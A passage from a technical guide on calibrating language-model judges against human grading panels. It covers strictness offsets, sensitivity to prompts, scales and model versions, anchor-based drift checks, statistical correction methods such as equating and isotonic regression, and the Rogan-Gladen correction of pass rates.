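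A judge can have a small average offset and still be useless. On average, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.40 points below examiner B, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.40 points above. Opus's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with B's, but Mini's had a correlation of −0.21 because it gave high scores to almost any answer that reached the right conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.67 points below the three examiners, but every score it gave was either 3.5 or 7.5. Adding 0.67 would change these to 4.17 and 8.17, so Haiku still could not give an average answer an average score.

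Even after its strictness is removed, a judge may also be much less dependable on some criteria than on others. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by humans and by 17 small LLM judges. They called a rating task hard for a group of raters if the gap between the ratings and the model's predictions was above that group's median. Checking whether a summary was faithful to its source was hard for the judges in 75% of cases and for the humans in 51%. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

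The choice of human raters also mattered here. When Cong and colleagues used only the seven larger judges, the rank correlation between human and machine estimates of quality was 0.41 with experts and crowdworkers combined, and 0.69 with the experts alone. Even with the experts alone, the cases that were hard for them were barely more likely than the others to be hard for the judges, with a rank correlation of only 0.09 between the two groups' leftover errors.

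A team can look for these problems by calculating the offset separately for each system, criterion and score level, with an uncertainty interval for each. Small groups will differ by chance, so a gap between two of them is a reason to score more cases in those groups before correcting anything. If the gap persists, the team needs either a separate offset for each group or a rubric that is clearer on the point where the raters disagree.

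## Settling the judge's instructions, scale and version

An offset applies only to the judge it was measured on, meaning a model together with its instructions, scoring scale and settings. Suppose a judge scores a point below the panel and the team adds a point to every score. If someone later rewords the prompt and the judge starts scoring half a point higher, the corrected scores will be half a point too high, and the team won't be able to tell from the scores alone. A team should therefore finish choosing the judge before measuring the offset, and measure it again after any change.

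Small changes in a judge's prompt can make it stricter. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro score about 1,500 chatbot responses under two prompts. The second prompt included instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. Under that prompt, the average helpfulness score fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Helpfulness scores under the two prompts had a correlation of 0.90, so the model became stricter but ranked the responses in much the same order.

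Harsher wording can stop a judge from working. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), language models graded a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and marked by two people. The best set-up had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, less than the 2.61-point difference between the two human graders. But a short preamble about being a strict grader pushed the average error to 8 points or more for 14 of the 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and three models stopped grading. Two sentences about withholding credit caused the damage, not the stern tone. One of them, "never give partial credit", alone made two of three models stop grading.

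### A plain rubric usually did best

Many teams try to improve a judge by making its instructions more elaborate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- Single rubric: the judge gets the rubric and the work in one prompt and returns a score.
- Rewritten rubric: a language model first expands the rubric with a grader persona, decision rules and examples.
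- List of items: the judge checks each required item in a separate call, and the score is the number of items met.
- Decomposed criteria: a language model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, each with its own weight.
- Optimised prompt: a program called DSPy tries variations of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error on practice examples.

They tested these methods with five models on four sets of work that experts had scored. The table gives the average error across the five models as a percentage of the scoring range.

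| Work | Single rubric | Rewritten rubric | List of items | Decomposed criteria | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | 12.9 | 13.5 | – | 15.6 | 25.8 |
| Chatbots' responses to harmful requests | 11.9 | 45.4 | – | 25.7 | 20.5 |
| 48 biology answers | 16.8 | 18.2 | 14.6 | – | 21.5 |
| 70 records of AI agents doing a biology task | 5.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | – | 19.0 |

The single rubric had the lowest error on three of the four sets. The list of items did better on the biology answers, but nearly all of that gain came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26% to 16%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric.

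Automatic optimisation often made the judges much worse. GPT-4o's error on the essays rose from 12% to 33%. Dev and colleagues suggest that the program overfitted, tuning the prompts to peculiarities of the practice examples. GPT-4.1 wrote each of these examples to match a target score, and a second model checked them.

The results for decomposed criteria, whose weights were set using the same kind of practice examples, support this explanation. GPT-4.1 mini's error was 9% on the synthetic essays and 14% on the real ones. The synthetic essays may also have been easier to grade, because the researchers kept an example only if the second model gave it the target score, which would tend to remove borderline cases.

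Overfitting can't explain everything, because rewriting the rubric involved no tuning yet nearly quadrupled the error on the responses to harmful requests. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% on those responses. With the optimised prompt, four models had the same error on the agent records, 18.8%. Different models rarely make identical mistakes, so these prompts may have led them to give nearly every case the same score.

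Better optimisers may avoid some of these problems. According to *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, existing optimisers often add conflicting rules to the prompt by combining unrelated errors into a single revision. The paper proposes an alternative.

The five models RAND tested are now old, and none was a reasoning model. RAND also reports only the size of the judges' errors, not their direction, so its results don't show which methods made the judges strict. Still, the results are a good reason to start with the panel's own rubric and add complexity only if it reduces the error on real cases the panel has scored.

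Scoring each criterion in a separate call may still be worthwhile when people will use the individual scores. Sunkavalli found that doing this for five essay criteria roughly halved halo (one impression affecting all the scores). The offset needs to be measured again after such a change. When Sunkavalli replaced the five criteria with a single overall score, some judges became stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

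### Graded examples in the prompt

A prompt can also include work that the panel has already scored. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored short biology answers with ten examples in the prompt, five positive and five negative. Ten examples had worked better than two, four, six or eight, both overall and on answers of middling quality. Ten was the largest number tested, so the best number could be higher.

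The choice of examples matters as well as their number. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that estimated each example's grade and were then told the correct one. Choosing examples that resembled the essay to be graded did not help, because very good or very bad examples pulled the next grade towards their own. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

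A fixed set of examples also makes calibration easier. If the examples change from case to case, the judge's strictness may change too, and a single correction can't remove that variation. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) offers software that balances the examples by verdict, so that they aren't nearly all passes or fails.

Scored examples in the prompt may improve agreement only slightly, as with the British bioscience essays. They also use up panel scores, because a case can't be used to measure the offset once the judge has been given the panel's score for it.

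### The scale

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items once on each of three scales. All raters could use fractions, so the scales differed only in their range.

| Scale | Intraclass correlation between the human and model averages | Average gap, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

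The 0 to 5 scale gave slightly higher agreement overall, but it wasn't best for every task. Agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale for answers in chatbot conversations and on the 0 to 100 scale for the similarity of two sentences. With only 25 items per task, some of these differences may be due to chance. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models at four temperatures, and the 0 to 5 scale was clearly best in five of the eight cases, so it is only a reasonable default.

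Rescaling a model's scores from one scale doesn't reliably reproduce the scores it gives on another. When scores on 0–5 and 0–10 scales were compared after rescaling, the average intraclass correlation was 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.73 for chatbot answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A team therefore can't double a correction fitted on a 0–5 scale and use it on a 0–10 scale.

Adding categories to a scale is different from widening its range. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 label students' science answers. It matched the human label 76% of the time with two labels and 57% with five, while kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Agreement on pass-or-fail labels is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model would award partial credit. The result doesn't show that a five-point scale is worse than a two-point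 one, because more labels leave more room for disagreement and these five included types of error such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant".

### Why repeated calls don't remove strictness

A model can give the same work different scores on different occasions, and averaging several calls reduces this randomness. It leaves the strictness untouched, because every call is equally strict on average. The typical error, measured as before by the root mean squared error, has three parts:

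typical error² = offset² + scatter² + randomness² / number of calls

Scatter is the judge's lasting disagreement with the panel on individual cases, after allowing for the offset. More calls reduce only the last term.

Averaged over three calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays had an offset of −189 points and a typical error of 243. If its scores varied between calls about as much as the average for the twelve judges, a standard deviation of 43 points, its typical error would be 246 with one call and 242 with an unlimited number. Removing the offset instead would reduce the error to 153.

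Repeated calls can remove some strictness near the ends of a scale, where random errors can go only one way. They probably did so in the programming course that Korthals and colleagues studied. Averaging several different models can also reduce strictness, but only if some are lenient enough to offset the strict ones.

Repeated calls are more useful for finding doubtful cases. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each answer and sent the answer to a human when too few runs agreed. With five labels, the strictest setting in effect required all ten runs to agree. At that setting, the judge labelled 54% of the answers and matched the human label on 64% of those, up from 59% at the loosest setting. More than a third of its labels therefore differed from the human ones even when all ten runs agreed.

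### New versions

Replacing a model with its successor can change the scores more than most edits to a prompt. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the same Brazilian essays, which have a maximum score of 1,000:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
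| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would see its average score fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. That is about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

A newer model can be stricter or more lenient than its predecessor. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested successive versions of three open-weight models on machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations of the scores. In a later test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on one set of proposals and 0.73 on a larger set.

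A new version can also change more than the overall level of the scores. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on the strongest third, by 0.43. Adding a constant to its scores would widen the gap with Gemma 3 for one of those groups. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its predecessor had not. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would probably not have noticed the identical scores.

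Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each of these problems. If only the level of the scores has changed, the team can recalibrate. If the order has changed by more than the judge's normal randomness would explain, the team should rescore all the work with the new version or keep the old one. If the new version gives most cases the same score, the team should not use it, since no correction can recover differences that the scores don't record.

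### Anchor cases

When average scores fall, either the work has got worse or the judge has become stricter. To tell which, the judge can periodically rescore anchor cases, a fixed set that the panel has also scored. Because the work in these cases never changes, a systematic change in the judge's scores for them must come from the judge.

Sunkavalli tested how many anchors a team needs by comparing two versions' scores on the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, each with at least 86% probability. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays.

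The standard error explains why. From one version to the next, the changes in individual essays' scores had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. Even at 47, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors from zero. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the same shift is about four standard errors from zero.

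Teams also need to check the judge when they haven't changed anything, because a provider can update a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. Sunkavalli rescored a fixed set of 12 essays and discovered that Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Yitao Li simulated a team that ran an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, but over many tests the team got at least one in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets, in which a gambler starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten dollars, however often the team checks. With this kind of test, false alarms occurred in 2 of 60 runs.

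Detecting small shifts still takes many anchor scores. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, most average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on the 0 to 1 scale. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 ordinary cases, the test detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five cases, it detected it in every run on chatbot responses and in 83% of runs on summaries.

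The anchors should resemble the real work. Zhang and Yang's anchors included proposals selected as clearly sound or clearly flawed, and on these Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations. On a broader set of proposals, the difference was 0.11, which could be due to chance. A small set of anchors can therefore show that a judge has changed without reliably showing how large the correction should be.

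In practice, a team can follow this routine:

1. Choose the prompt, examples, scale, temperature and number of calls, and use a dated model version if the provider offers one. Record all of these with the scores.
2. Score the overlap set with that exact judge, then measure the offset and fit any correction.
3. Keep enough anchor cases to detect the smallest shift that would affect a decision.
4. Rescore the anchors on a schedule and before any planned change to the judge.
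5. If the scores move, rescore the whole overlap set with the new judge and fit the correction again.

The panel doesn't need to score anything again for the last step, as long as its standard hasn't changed. This step also lets a team compare results from before and after a version change. In Sunkavalli's simulation of the move from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, a separate correction for each version, based on 100 essays, removed the false 133-point drop on average. The remaining error was no more than 13 points in 95% of the simulated cases.

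## Fitting a correction to individual scores

The rater models described earlier estimate how strict a judge is. The five methods here use the overlap set to fit a rule that corrects the judge's scores directly.

A team may want each corrected score to be close to the one the panel would have given, and may also want the corrected scores to vary as much as the panel's do. No correction can achieve both unless the judge and the panel agree very closely. Much of the difference between the methods is in which of these goals they are designed to achieve.

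The following example applies to the first three methods. The panel's scores have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The judge's scores have a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The correlation r between the two sets of scores is 0.6.

### Adding a constant

The simplest rule removes the offset:

corrected score = judge score − offset

The offset here is −1, so the correction adds one point to every score. Exam boards use the same method to link two versions of a test. *Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives an example in which the same students average 72 on one version and 77 on the other, so a 70 on the easier version counts as a 65.

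Adding a constant to every score assumes that the judge is equally strict with weak and strong work. If the judge halves the differences between essays, as in the earlier example, the corrected scores will be too high for the weak essays and too low for the strong ones. A constant can also push scores off the scale. On a five-point scale, adding 1 turns a 5 into a 6, and cutting it back to 5 lowers the average again.

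In the example the judge's scores vary too much, and a constant does nothing about that. The typical error after adding a point is

√(panel spread² + judge spread² − 2 × r × panel spread × judge spread) = √(0.81 + 1.44 − 1.30) = 0.98

Giving every case the panel's mean score, without using the judge, would have a typical error of only 0.90. But judge scores corrected by a constant still distinguish good cases from bad ones, which a single score can't.

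### Least-squares regression

Least-squares regression fits the straight line that makes the average squared gap from the panel's scores as small as possible:

corrected score = panel mean + slope × (judge score − judge mean)

slope = r × panel spread / judge spread

The slope here is 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.45, so two answers that the judge scores one point apart are 0.45 points apart after correction. The typical error is the panel's spread times √(1 − r²), or 0.72, which is the smallest any straight line can give on the cases used to fit it.

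The slope is uncertain when it is fitted to few cases. Its 95% interval extends about 0.4 either way with 10 cases, 0.2 with 30 and 0.1 with 100. With 10 cases, a team could easily fit a slope near zero, and the correction would then discard most of the information in the judge's scores.

A straight line also can't follow a curved relationship, however many cases the team collects. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) simulated a strict judge whose scores had a curved relationship to the reference scores, which came from GPT-4. A line fitted to 100 cases cut the average absolute error from 0.74 to 0.36, and fitting it to 1,500 cases made no difference. A small neural network, which can fit a curve, had an error of 0.34 with 100 cases and 0.32 with 1,500, so the line achieved most of the network's improvement. Because the curve was built into the simulation, the result doesn't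 show how often real judges need a curved correction.

The slope also depends on which set of scores is predicted from the other. Kane (2021) points out in *Symmetric Least Squares Estimates of Functional Relationships* that least-squares lines are not reversible. If a team predicted the judge's scores from the panel's and then inverted that line, it would get a slope of 1.25 instead of 0.45.

### Linear equating

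Linear equating matches the panel's mean and spread by leaving r out of the slope:

slope = panel spread / judge spread

This gives 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75. The typical error is the panel's spread times √(2 × (1 − r)), which is 0.80. The table compares the three rules.

| Judge score | Constant | Least squares | Linear equating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.88 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
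| 4 | 5.00 | 4.23 | 4.65 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 5.40 |
| Spread of corrected scores | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Typical error | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Exam boards prefer equating because it treats the two tests alike. Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score, and nobody gains by taking one version rather than the other. But this works well only when the two tests measure nearly the same thing. Moses (2014), in *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions*, calculated how much each method reduces the typical error compared with giving everyone the mean:

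| Correlation | Least squares | Linear equating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 8% | −10% |

The choice hardly matters when the correlation is above 0.8. Below 0.5, equating predicts individual scores less accurately than using the panel's overall mean for every item. Judges' correlations often fall between these values (the median in the medical studies mentioned earlier was 0.69), so the choice matters more for them than for two versions of an exam.

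Equating ignores the correlation between the judge's scores and the human's, so it can make a useless judge look well calibrated. On the Thai bar exam, GPT-5.4 Mini's scores had a correlation of −0.21 with one examiner's. Equating would give them the same mean and spread as the examiner's, but the answers the examiner scored higher would still tend to get lower scores from the judge.

A rule fitted on one group of cases may not suit another. Dorans and Holland (2000) explain in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* that when two tests aren't interchangeable, the conversion between them can differ from one population to the next. A judge and a panel whose scores correlate at 0.6 are far from interchangeable, so a rule fitted on one system's answers needs checking on another's.

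### Equipercentile equating

Equipercentile equating replaces each judge score with the panel score at the same percentile. Suppose the judge gives 10% of answers a 2, 60% a 3 and 30% a 4, while the panel gives 10% a 1, 60% a 4 and 30% a 5. Equating then turns 2 into 1, 3 into 4 and 4 into 5. Adding a constant or applying a straight-line formula could not produce this mapping, because the gap between 2 and 3 grows to three points while the gap between 3 and 4 stays at one.

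Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, call the method quantile matching and write it as

corrected score = F_panel⁻¹(F_judge(judge score))

F_judge gives the share of the judge's scores at or below a given score, and F_panel⁻¹ finds the panel score with the same share of the panel's scores at or below it.

Kolen applied the method to two versions of a 40-question mathematics test taken by over 3,000 students. A score of 20 on one version had the same rank as about 17 on the other, and 25 had the same rank as about 23. Linear equating gave similar results in the middle of the range but different ones at the extremes, where few students scored. Matching scores by rank needs more cases than the simpler methods, and analysts often smooth the curve so that it doesn't follow random bumps in the data.

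Real judge scores rarely correspond to panel scores as neatly as in the first example. If a judge gives 60% of the answers a 3, and the panel gives some of those answers a 3 and others a 4, the rule still has to give them all the same corrected score.

Like linear equating, the method does not use information about which judge score belongs to which panel score, so shuffling the judge's scores among the cases would not change the fitted rule. The corrected score never falls as the judge's score rises, so Morandi's further warning that the method could turn a high judge score into a low corrected one is wrong.

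### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression keeps the aim of least squares but drops the straight line. It looks for the values closest to the panel's scores, in squared distance, that never fall as the judge's score rises. Suppose an overlap set of 38 cases looks like this:

| Judge score | Cases | Panel's mean | Isotonic regression | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.60 | 2.68 |
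| 2 | 10 | 3.4 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.2 | 3.29 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.1 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.6 | 4.60 | 4.41 |

The panel's mean rises at every step except one. The cases that the judge scored 3 have a lower panel mean than those it scored 2. The method pools these two groups and gives both their combined average:

(10 × 3.4 + 12 × 3.2) / 22 = 72.4 / 22 = 3.29

The method then checks the pooled value against its neighbours. Since 3.29 lies between 2.6 and 4.1, the fit is finished. If the pooled value had been above 4.1, the method would have pooled the 4s as well.

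Pooling leaves the average unchanged, so the panel's scores and the corrected scores both have a mean of 3.47 over all 38 cases. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the two means always match on the cases used for fitting. Isotonic regression therefore brings the offset to zero on those cases, as it did in the hospital study.

With only five possible judge scores, isotonic regression is little more than a table of panel averages. Its weakness is clearest at the ends of the scale. For example, the value for a judge score of 5 is based on three cases, and if panel scores for such cases have a standard deviation of 0.8, its standard error is about 0.46. Pooling also gives the same corrected score to answers that the judge scored 2 and 3, even though the dip in panel averages that caused this may have been chance.

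Isotonic regression can also overfit. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested ways of correcting the combined verdicts of many judges and found that this method memorised the fitting data when the verdicts took few distinct values. A simpler curve with a penalty on extreme shapes did better.

### Why corrected scores bunch together

In the isotonic example, the correction mapped judge scores of 1 to 5 to scores of 2.6 to 4.6. This is range compression again, but now the correction causes it rather than the judge.

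As in the hospital study, each corrected score is the average of the panel's scores for cases that the judge scored alike, so the corrected scores vary less than the panel's individual scores. A least-squares line also reduces the spread, to exactly r times the panel's spread on the fitted cases, where r is the correlation between the judge's and the panel's scores. If r is 0.6 and the panel's spread is 0.9, the corrected scores have a spread of 0.54.

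This matters most when a team counts cases below a safety threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, both raters' scores are normally distributed, and an answer counts as dangerous if the panel would score it below 2. The panel would find about 38 such answers. After a least-squares correction, one or two scores fall below 2. Adding a constant instead puts about 91 below 2, because the judge's scores vary too much. In the isotonic example, no corrected score can be below 2.6, so the count would be zero regardless of the panel's scores.

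Linear equating gives the right count, 38, but only about 11 of the 38 answers it picks out would be among the panel's 38. A hospital could publish the count with some confidence but couldn't rely on the list of cases.

The team can estimate the count better from the overlap set. For each judge score, it finds the share of overlap cases with that score that the panel scored below 2, then adds up those shares over all the cases the judge has scored. In the example, least squares predicts a panel score of 2.88 for an answer the judge scored 1, but the panel would score about 11% of such answers below 2. Each answer the judge scored 1 therefore adds 0.11 to the count instead of nothing.

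Capping scores at the top of the scale can also narrow their range. If a team adds a point to every score and caps the result at 5, answers that the judge scored 4 and 5 both become 5. Bassett and colleagues attributed the narrower range of their calibrated scores to this effect.

A team can separate the two effects by comparing the corrected scores with the panel's own scores on the overlap set. A lenient panel's scores also crowd near the top, because they cannot go above 5. If the corrected scores vary clearly less than the panel's and bunch towards the middle from both ends, the prediction method is responsible.

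Subasic and colleagues measured closeness and range on real ratings. They tested 17 corrections on five collections of chatbot answers and summaries, each rated by people on a five-point scale, with four models as judges. They set aside 30% of the ratings for testing. The table gives the median results for three of the corrections, and its first row is calculated from the improvements the paper lists. The distance is the average number of points a score would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

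| Correction | Average absolute error | Distance from the human distribution | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Least squares | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

All three corrections brought individual scores much closer to the human scores. Only quantile matching also brought the distribution of scores closer to the human one, and isotonic regression left the distribution slightly further away than no correction did.

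Quantile matching also had the lowest absolute error. This is consistent with the formulas above, because least squares minimises squared error, which weights large errors more heavily, so it need not give the lowest absolute error. The comparison with isotonic regression may be a little unfair, because Subasic and colleagues refitted quantile matching after every new rating and appear to report its best fit, while they fitted isotonic regression only once.

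### A test on Brazilian essays

Sunkavalli tried several corrections on the Brazilian practice essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. Each of 200 rounds used 100 randomly chosen essays to fit the corrections and 400 others to test them. The typical errors below are averages over the twelve judges. The pass-mark columns cover only Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, and use a pass mark of 600.

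| Correction | Typical error | Passed by humans, failed by Nova Lite | Failed by humans, passed by Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Constant | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Adding a constant achieved most of the possible improvement. Linear equating did slightly better, but Sunkavalli could not distinguish the two methods' performance at this sample size.

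Few essays were enough for the constant. The typical error was 167 points with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. These figures fit a simple formula almost perfectly:

typical error = 159 × √(1 + 1 / number of essays)

The 159 is the judges' scatter around their own offsets, which no constant correction can reduce. Scoring another thousand essays would therefore improve the result by less than a point.

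Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for equipercentile equating to overfitting, but the formulas suggest that it came from matching the spread of the human scores. Those scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' correlations with them averaged 0.515. At those values, the typical error should be 154 points for least squares and, even with unlimited essays, 177 for a method that matches the human spread. Equipercentile equating therefore performed about as well as such a method could. The method labelled linear equating was probably least squares, since it performed similarly.

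Giving every essay the human average score would have a typical error of 180 points. The uncorrected judges had a typical error of 191, so they were worse than this simple guess at estimating a single essay's score. The best correction improved on the guess by only 14%.

Applying the constant reduced Nova Lite's wrongful fails from 56% of all essays to 10%, but raised its wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. Overall, the share of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark fell from 57% to 26%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, which seems right when a quarter of the decisions would be wrong.

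Too many essays also passed with the constant correction. The average score was correct, but wrongful passes exceeded wrongful fails by six percentage points, which raised the pass rate above the human one by the same amount. This is probably because Nova Lite's scores varied only about half as much as the human ones, as estimated from its published error, offset and correlation. Most essays passed under the human reference, so scores bunched around the human average would mostly be passes.

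Equipercentile equating got the pass rate right, as it is designed to. It produced as many wrongful passes as wrongful fails, but their total was slightly higher, at 28%.

### What a correction can change

Any of these corrections can change the level of the scores and therefore how they compare with a fixed standard. For pass-or-fail decisions, correcting the scores is equivalent to moving the pass mark. If the rule turns a judge score of 480 into 600, passing every essay above 600 after correction is the same as passing every essay above 480 before it. Moving the pass mark can find the best balance between wrongful fails and wrongful passes, but it can't put a good essay above a bad one that the judge scored higher.

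Some corrections also change the gaps between systems. A one-point gap between two systems' average judge scores stays one point after adding a constant. In the running example, it shrinks to 0.75 points after linear equating and to 0.45 after least squares.

Least squares can make the gap between two systems' average scores too small. Suppose a judge's score is always the panel's score minus one, plus a random error that varies as much as the panel's scores do. A least-squares fit that predicts the panel's score from the judge's would then have a slope of 0.5. If the panel's averages for two systems are 4.0 and 3.2, the judge's averages over many answers will be close to 3.0 and 2.2, because the random errors mostly cancel out. Least squares would cut the gap from 0.8 to 0.4, while adding a constant would leave it unchanged. The shrinkage protects against error in a single score, but averaging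 has already removed most of that error. It is safer to correct averages separately, as the next section explains.

The order of individual cases is harder to change. None of these rules can swap two cases unless the least-squares slope is negative, although isotonic regression can make them tie. A straight line with a positive slope can't swap two systems' averages either, as long as no scores are cut off at the ends of the scale. A curve can. With the isotonic rule from the earlier table:

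| System | Judge scores | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3.00 | 3.70 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.25 | 3.49 |

System B led before the correction because a 3 counted for more than a 2. The rule treats 2 and 3 as equal, so System A's extra 4 now puts it ahead. If a chance dip in the overlap set caused the pooling, it also caused the change in ranking. A team whose ranking changes after an isotonic correction should check which step of the curve caused the change.

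The order can also change if the correction uses more than the judge's score. In the earlier example, a judge was a full point too strict with one system and 0.4 points too strict with the other. A separate constant for each system can correct this, but a single rule for all systems can't, because it adjusts equal scores by the same amount whichever system they came from.

Other information about the answer can also improve the correction. *Causal Judge Evaluation* includes answer length because judges often favour longer answers, and reports that this made the rankings more accurate. Two answers with the same judge score can then get different corrected scores, and a short answer can overtake a long one.

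### Choosing a method

Before fitting a correction, a team should plot the panel's average score at each level of the judge's score. The plot shows whether the relationship is roughly straight and which levels have too few cases to trust.

With fewer than about 30 cases, a constant is usually the only sensible correction, and only if the offset is clearly larger than its uncertainty. Between 30 and 100 cases, a least-squares line is reasonable, though Morandi estimates that adding cases beyond 30 to 50 improves it little. Subasic and colleagues found that with 200 cases, each method's error was 5% to 6% above the lowest it reached, compared with about 9% with 100 cases. Isotonic regression and equipercentile equating are worth using with a few hundred cases if the plot shows a bend that a line would miss. These numbers are per rule, so a team that wants a separate rule for each of ten systems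 needs about ten times as many cases.

The purpose matters as much as the sample size:

| What the scores are for | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Ranking cases or picking the best | No correction |
| Estimating the panel's score for one case | Least squares, or isotonic regression if the relationship bends |
| Matching the panel's pass rate or range of scores | Linear or equipercentile equating, if the correlation is well above 0.5 |
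| Counting cases below a threshold | The panel's share below the threshold at each judge score |
| Choosing which cases an expert should check | A cutoff on the raw scores, set with the overlap set |
| Comparing the averages of several systems | A correction to the averages |

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) first uses regression to combine a judge's scores on several traits into one prediction, then applies quantile matching to give the predictions the human range. The second step makes the scores look more like human ones, but by Moses's formulas it usually increases the squared error of individual scores.

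It is better to fit a separate correction rule for each task than to use one for all of them. In the tests by Subasic and colleagues, the choice of dataset mattered more than the method, the judge or the number of cases. Every method did poorly on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark that has a different rubric for each question. A judge can be strict on one rubric and lenient on another, and a single rule has to average over them.

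Teams that plan to correct the scores should also choose their judge by the error that remains after correction. On the Brazilian essays, removing Claude Sonnet 4.6's offset would cut its typical error from 243 points to 153, as calculated earlier. Nova 2 Lite starts at 165 but would improve only to about 163. Subasic and colleagues found that the average error of GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model, was about 0.14 points larger than GPT-5's before correction but only 0.02 larger afterwards. However, one of the smallest models they tested fell further behind after correction, so a cheap judge isn't always a safe substitute.

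Sometimes it is better not to correct the scores. Morandi suggests treating a least-squares slope that may be below 0.3 as a warning that the judge barely follows the reference. A low slope can also occur because the judge's scores vary too much, so the correlation is worth checking too. If the correlation is also close to zero, the corrected scores will all be near the panel's average, and the team would do better to revise the judge's instructions.

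## Correcting a reported average

Many reports need only one number for each system, such as its pass rate or average score. A team can correct that number directly and leave the individual scores alone. This avoids using a least-squares correction, which can shrink real gaps between systems.

### Working back from the judged pass rate

For pass-or-fail grades, the share of answers that a judge passes depends on the true pass rate t, the sensitivity q1 and the specificity q0, through the equation given earlier. Collecting the terms that contain t gives

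judged rate = t × (q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0)

and solving for t gives

estimated true rate = (judged rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the pass rate the judge would give if every answer were bad. The denominator, Youden's J, is the share of good answers the judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. J is 1 for a perfect judge. If J is 0, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true share of good answers from its verdicts.

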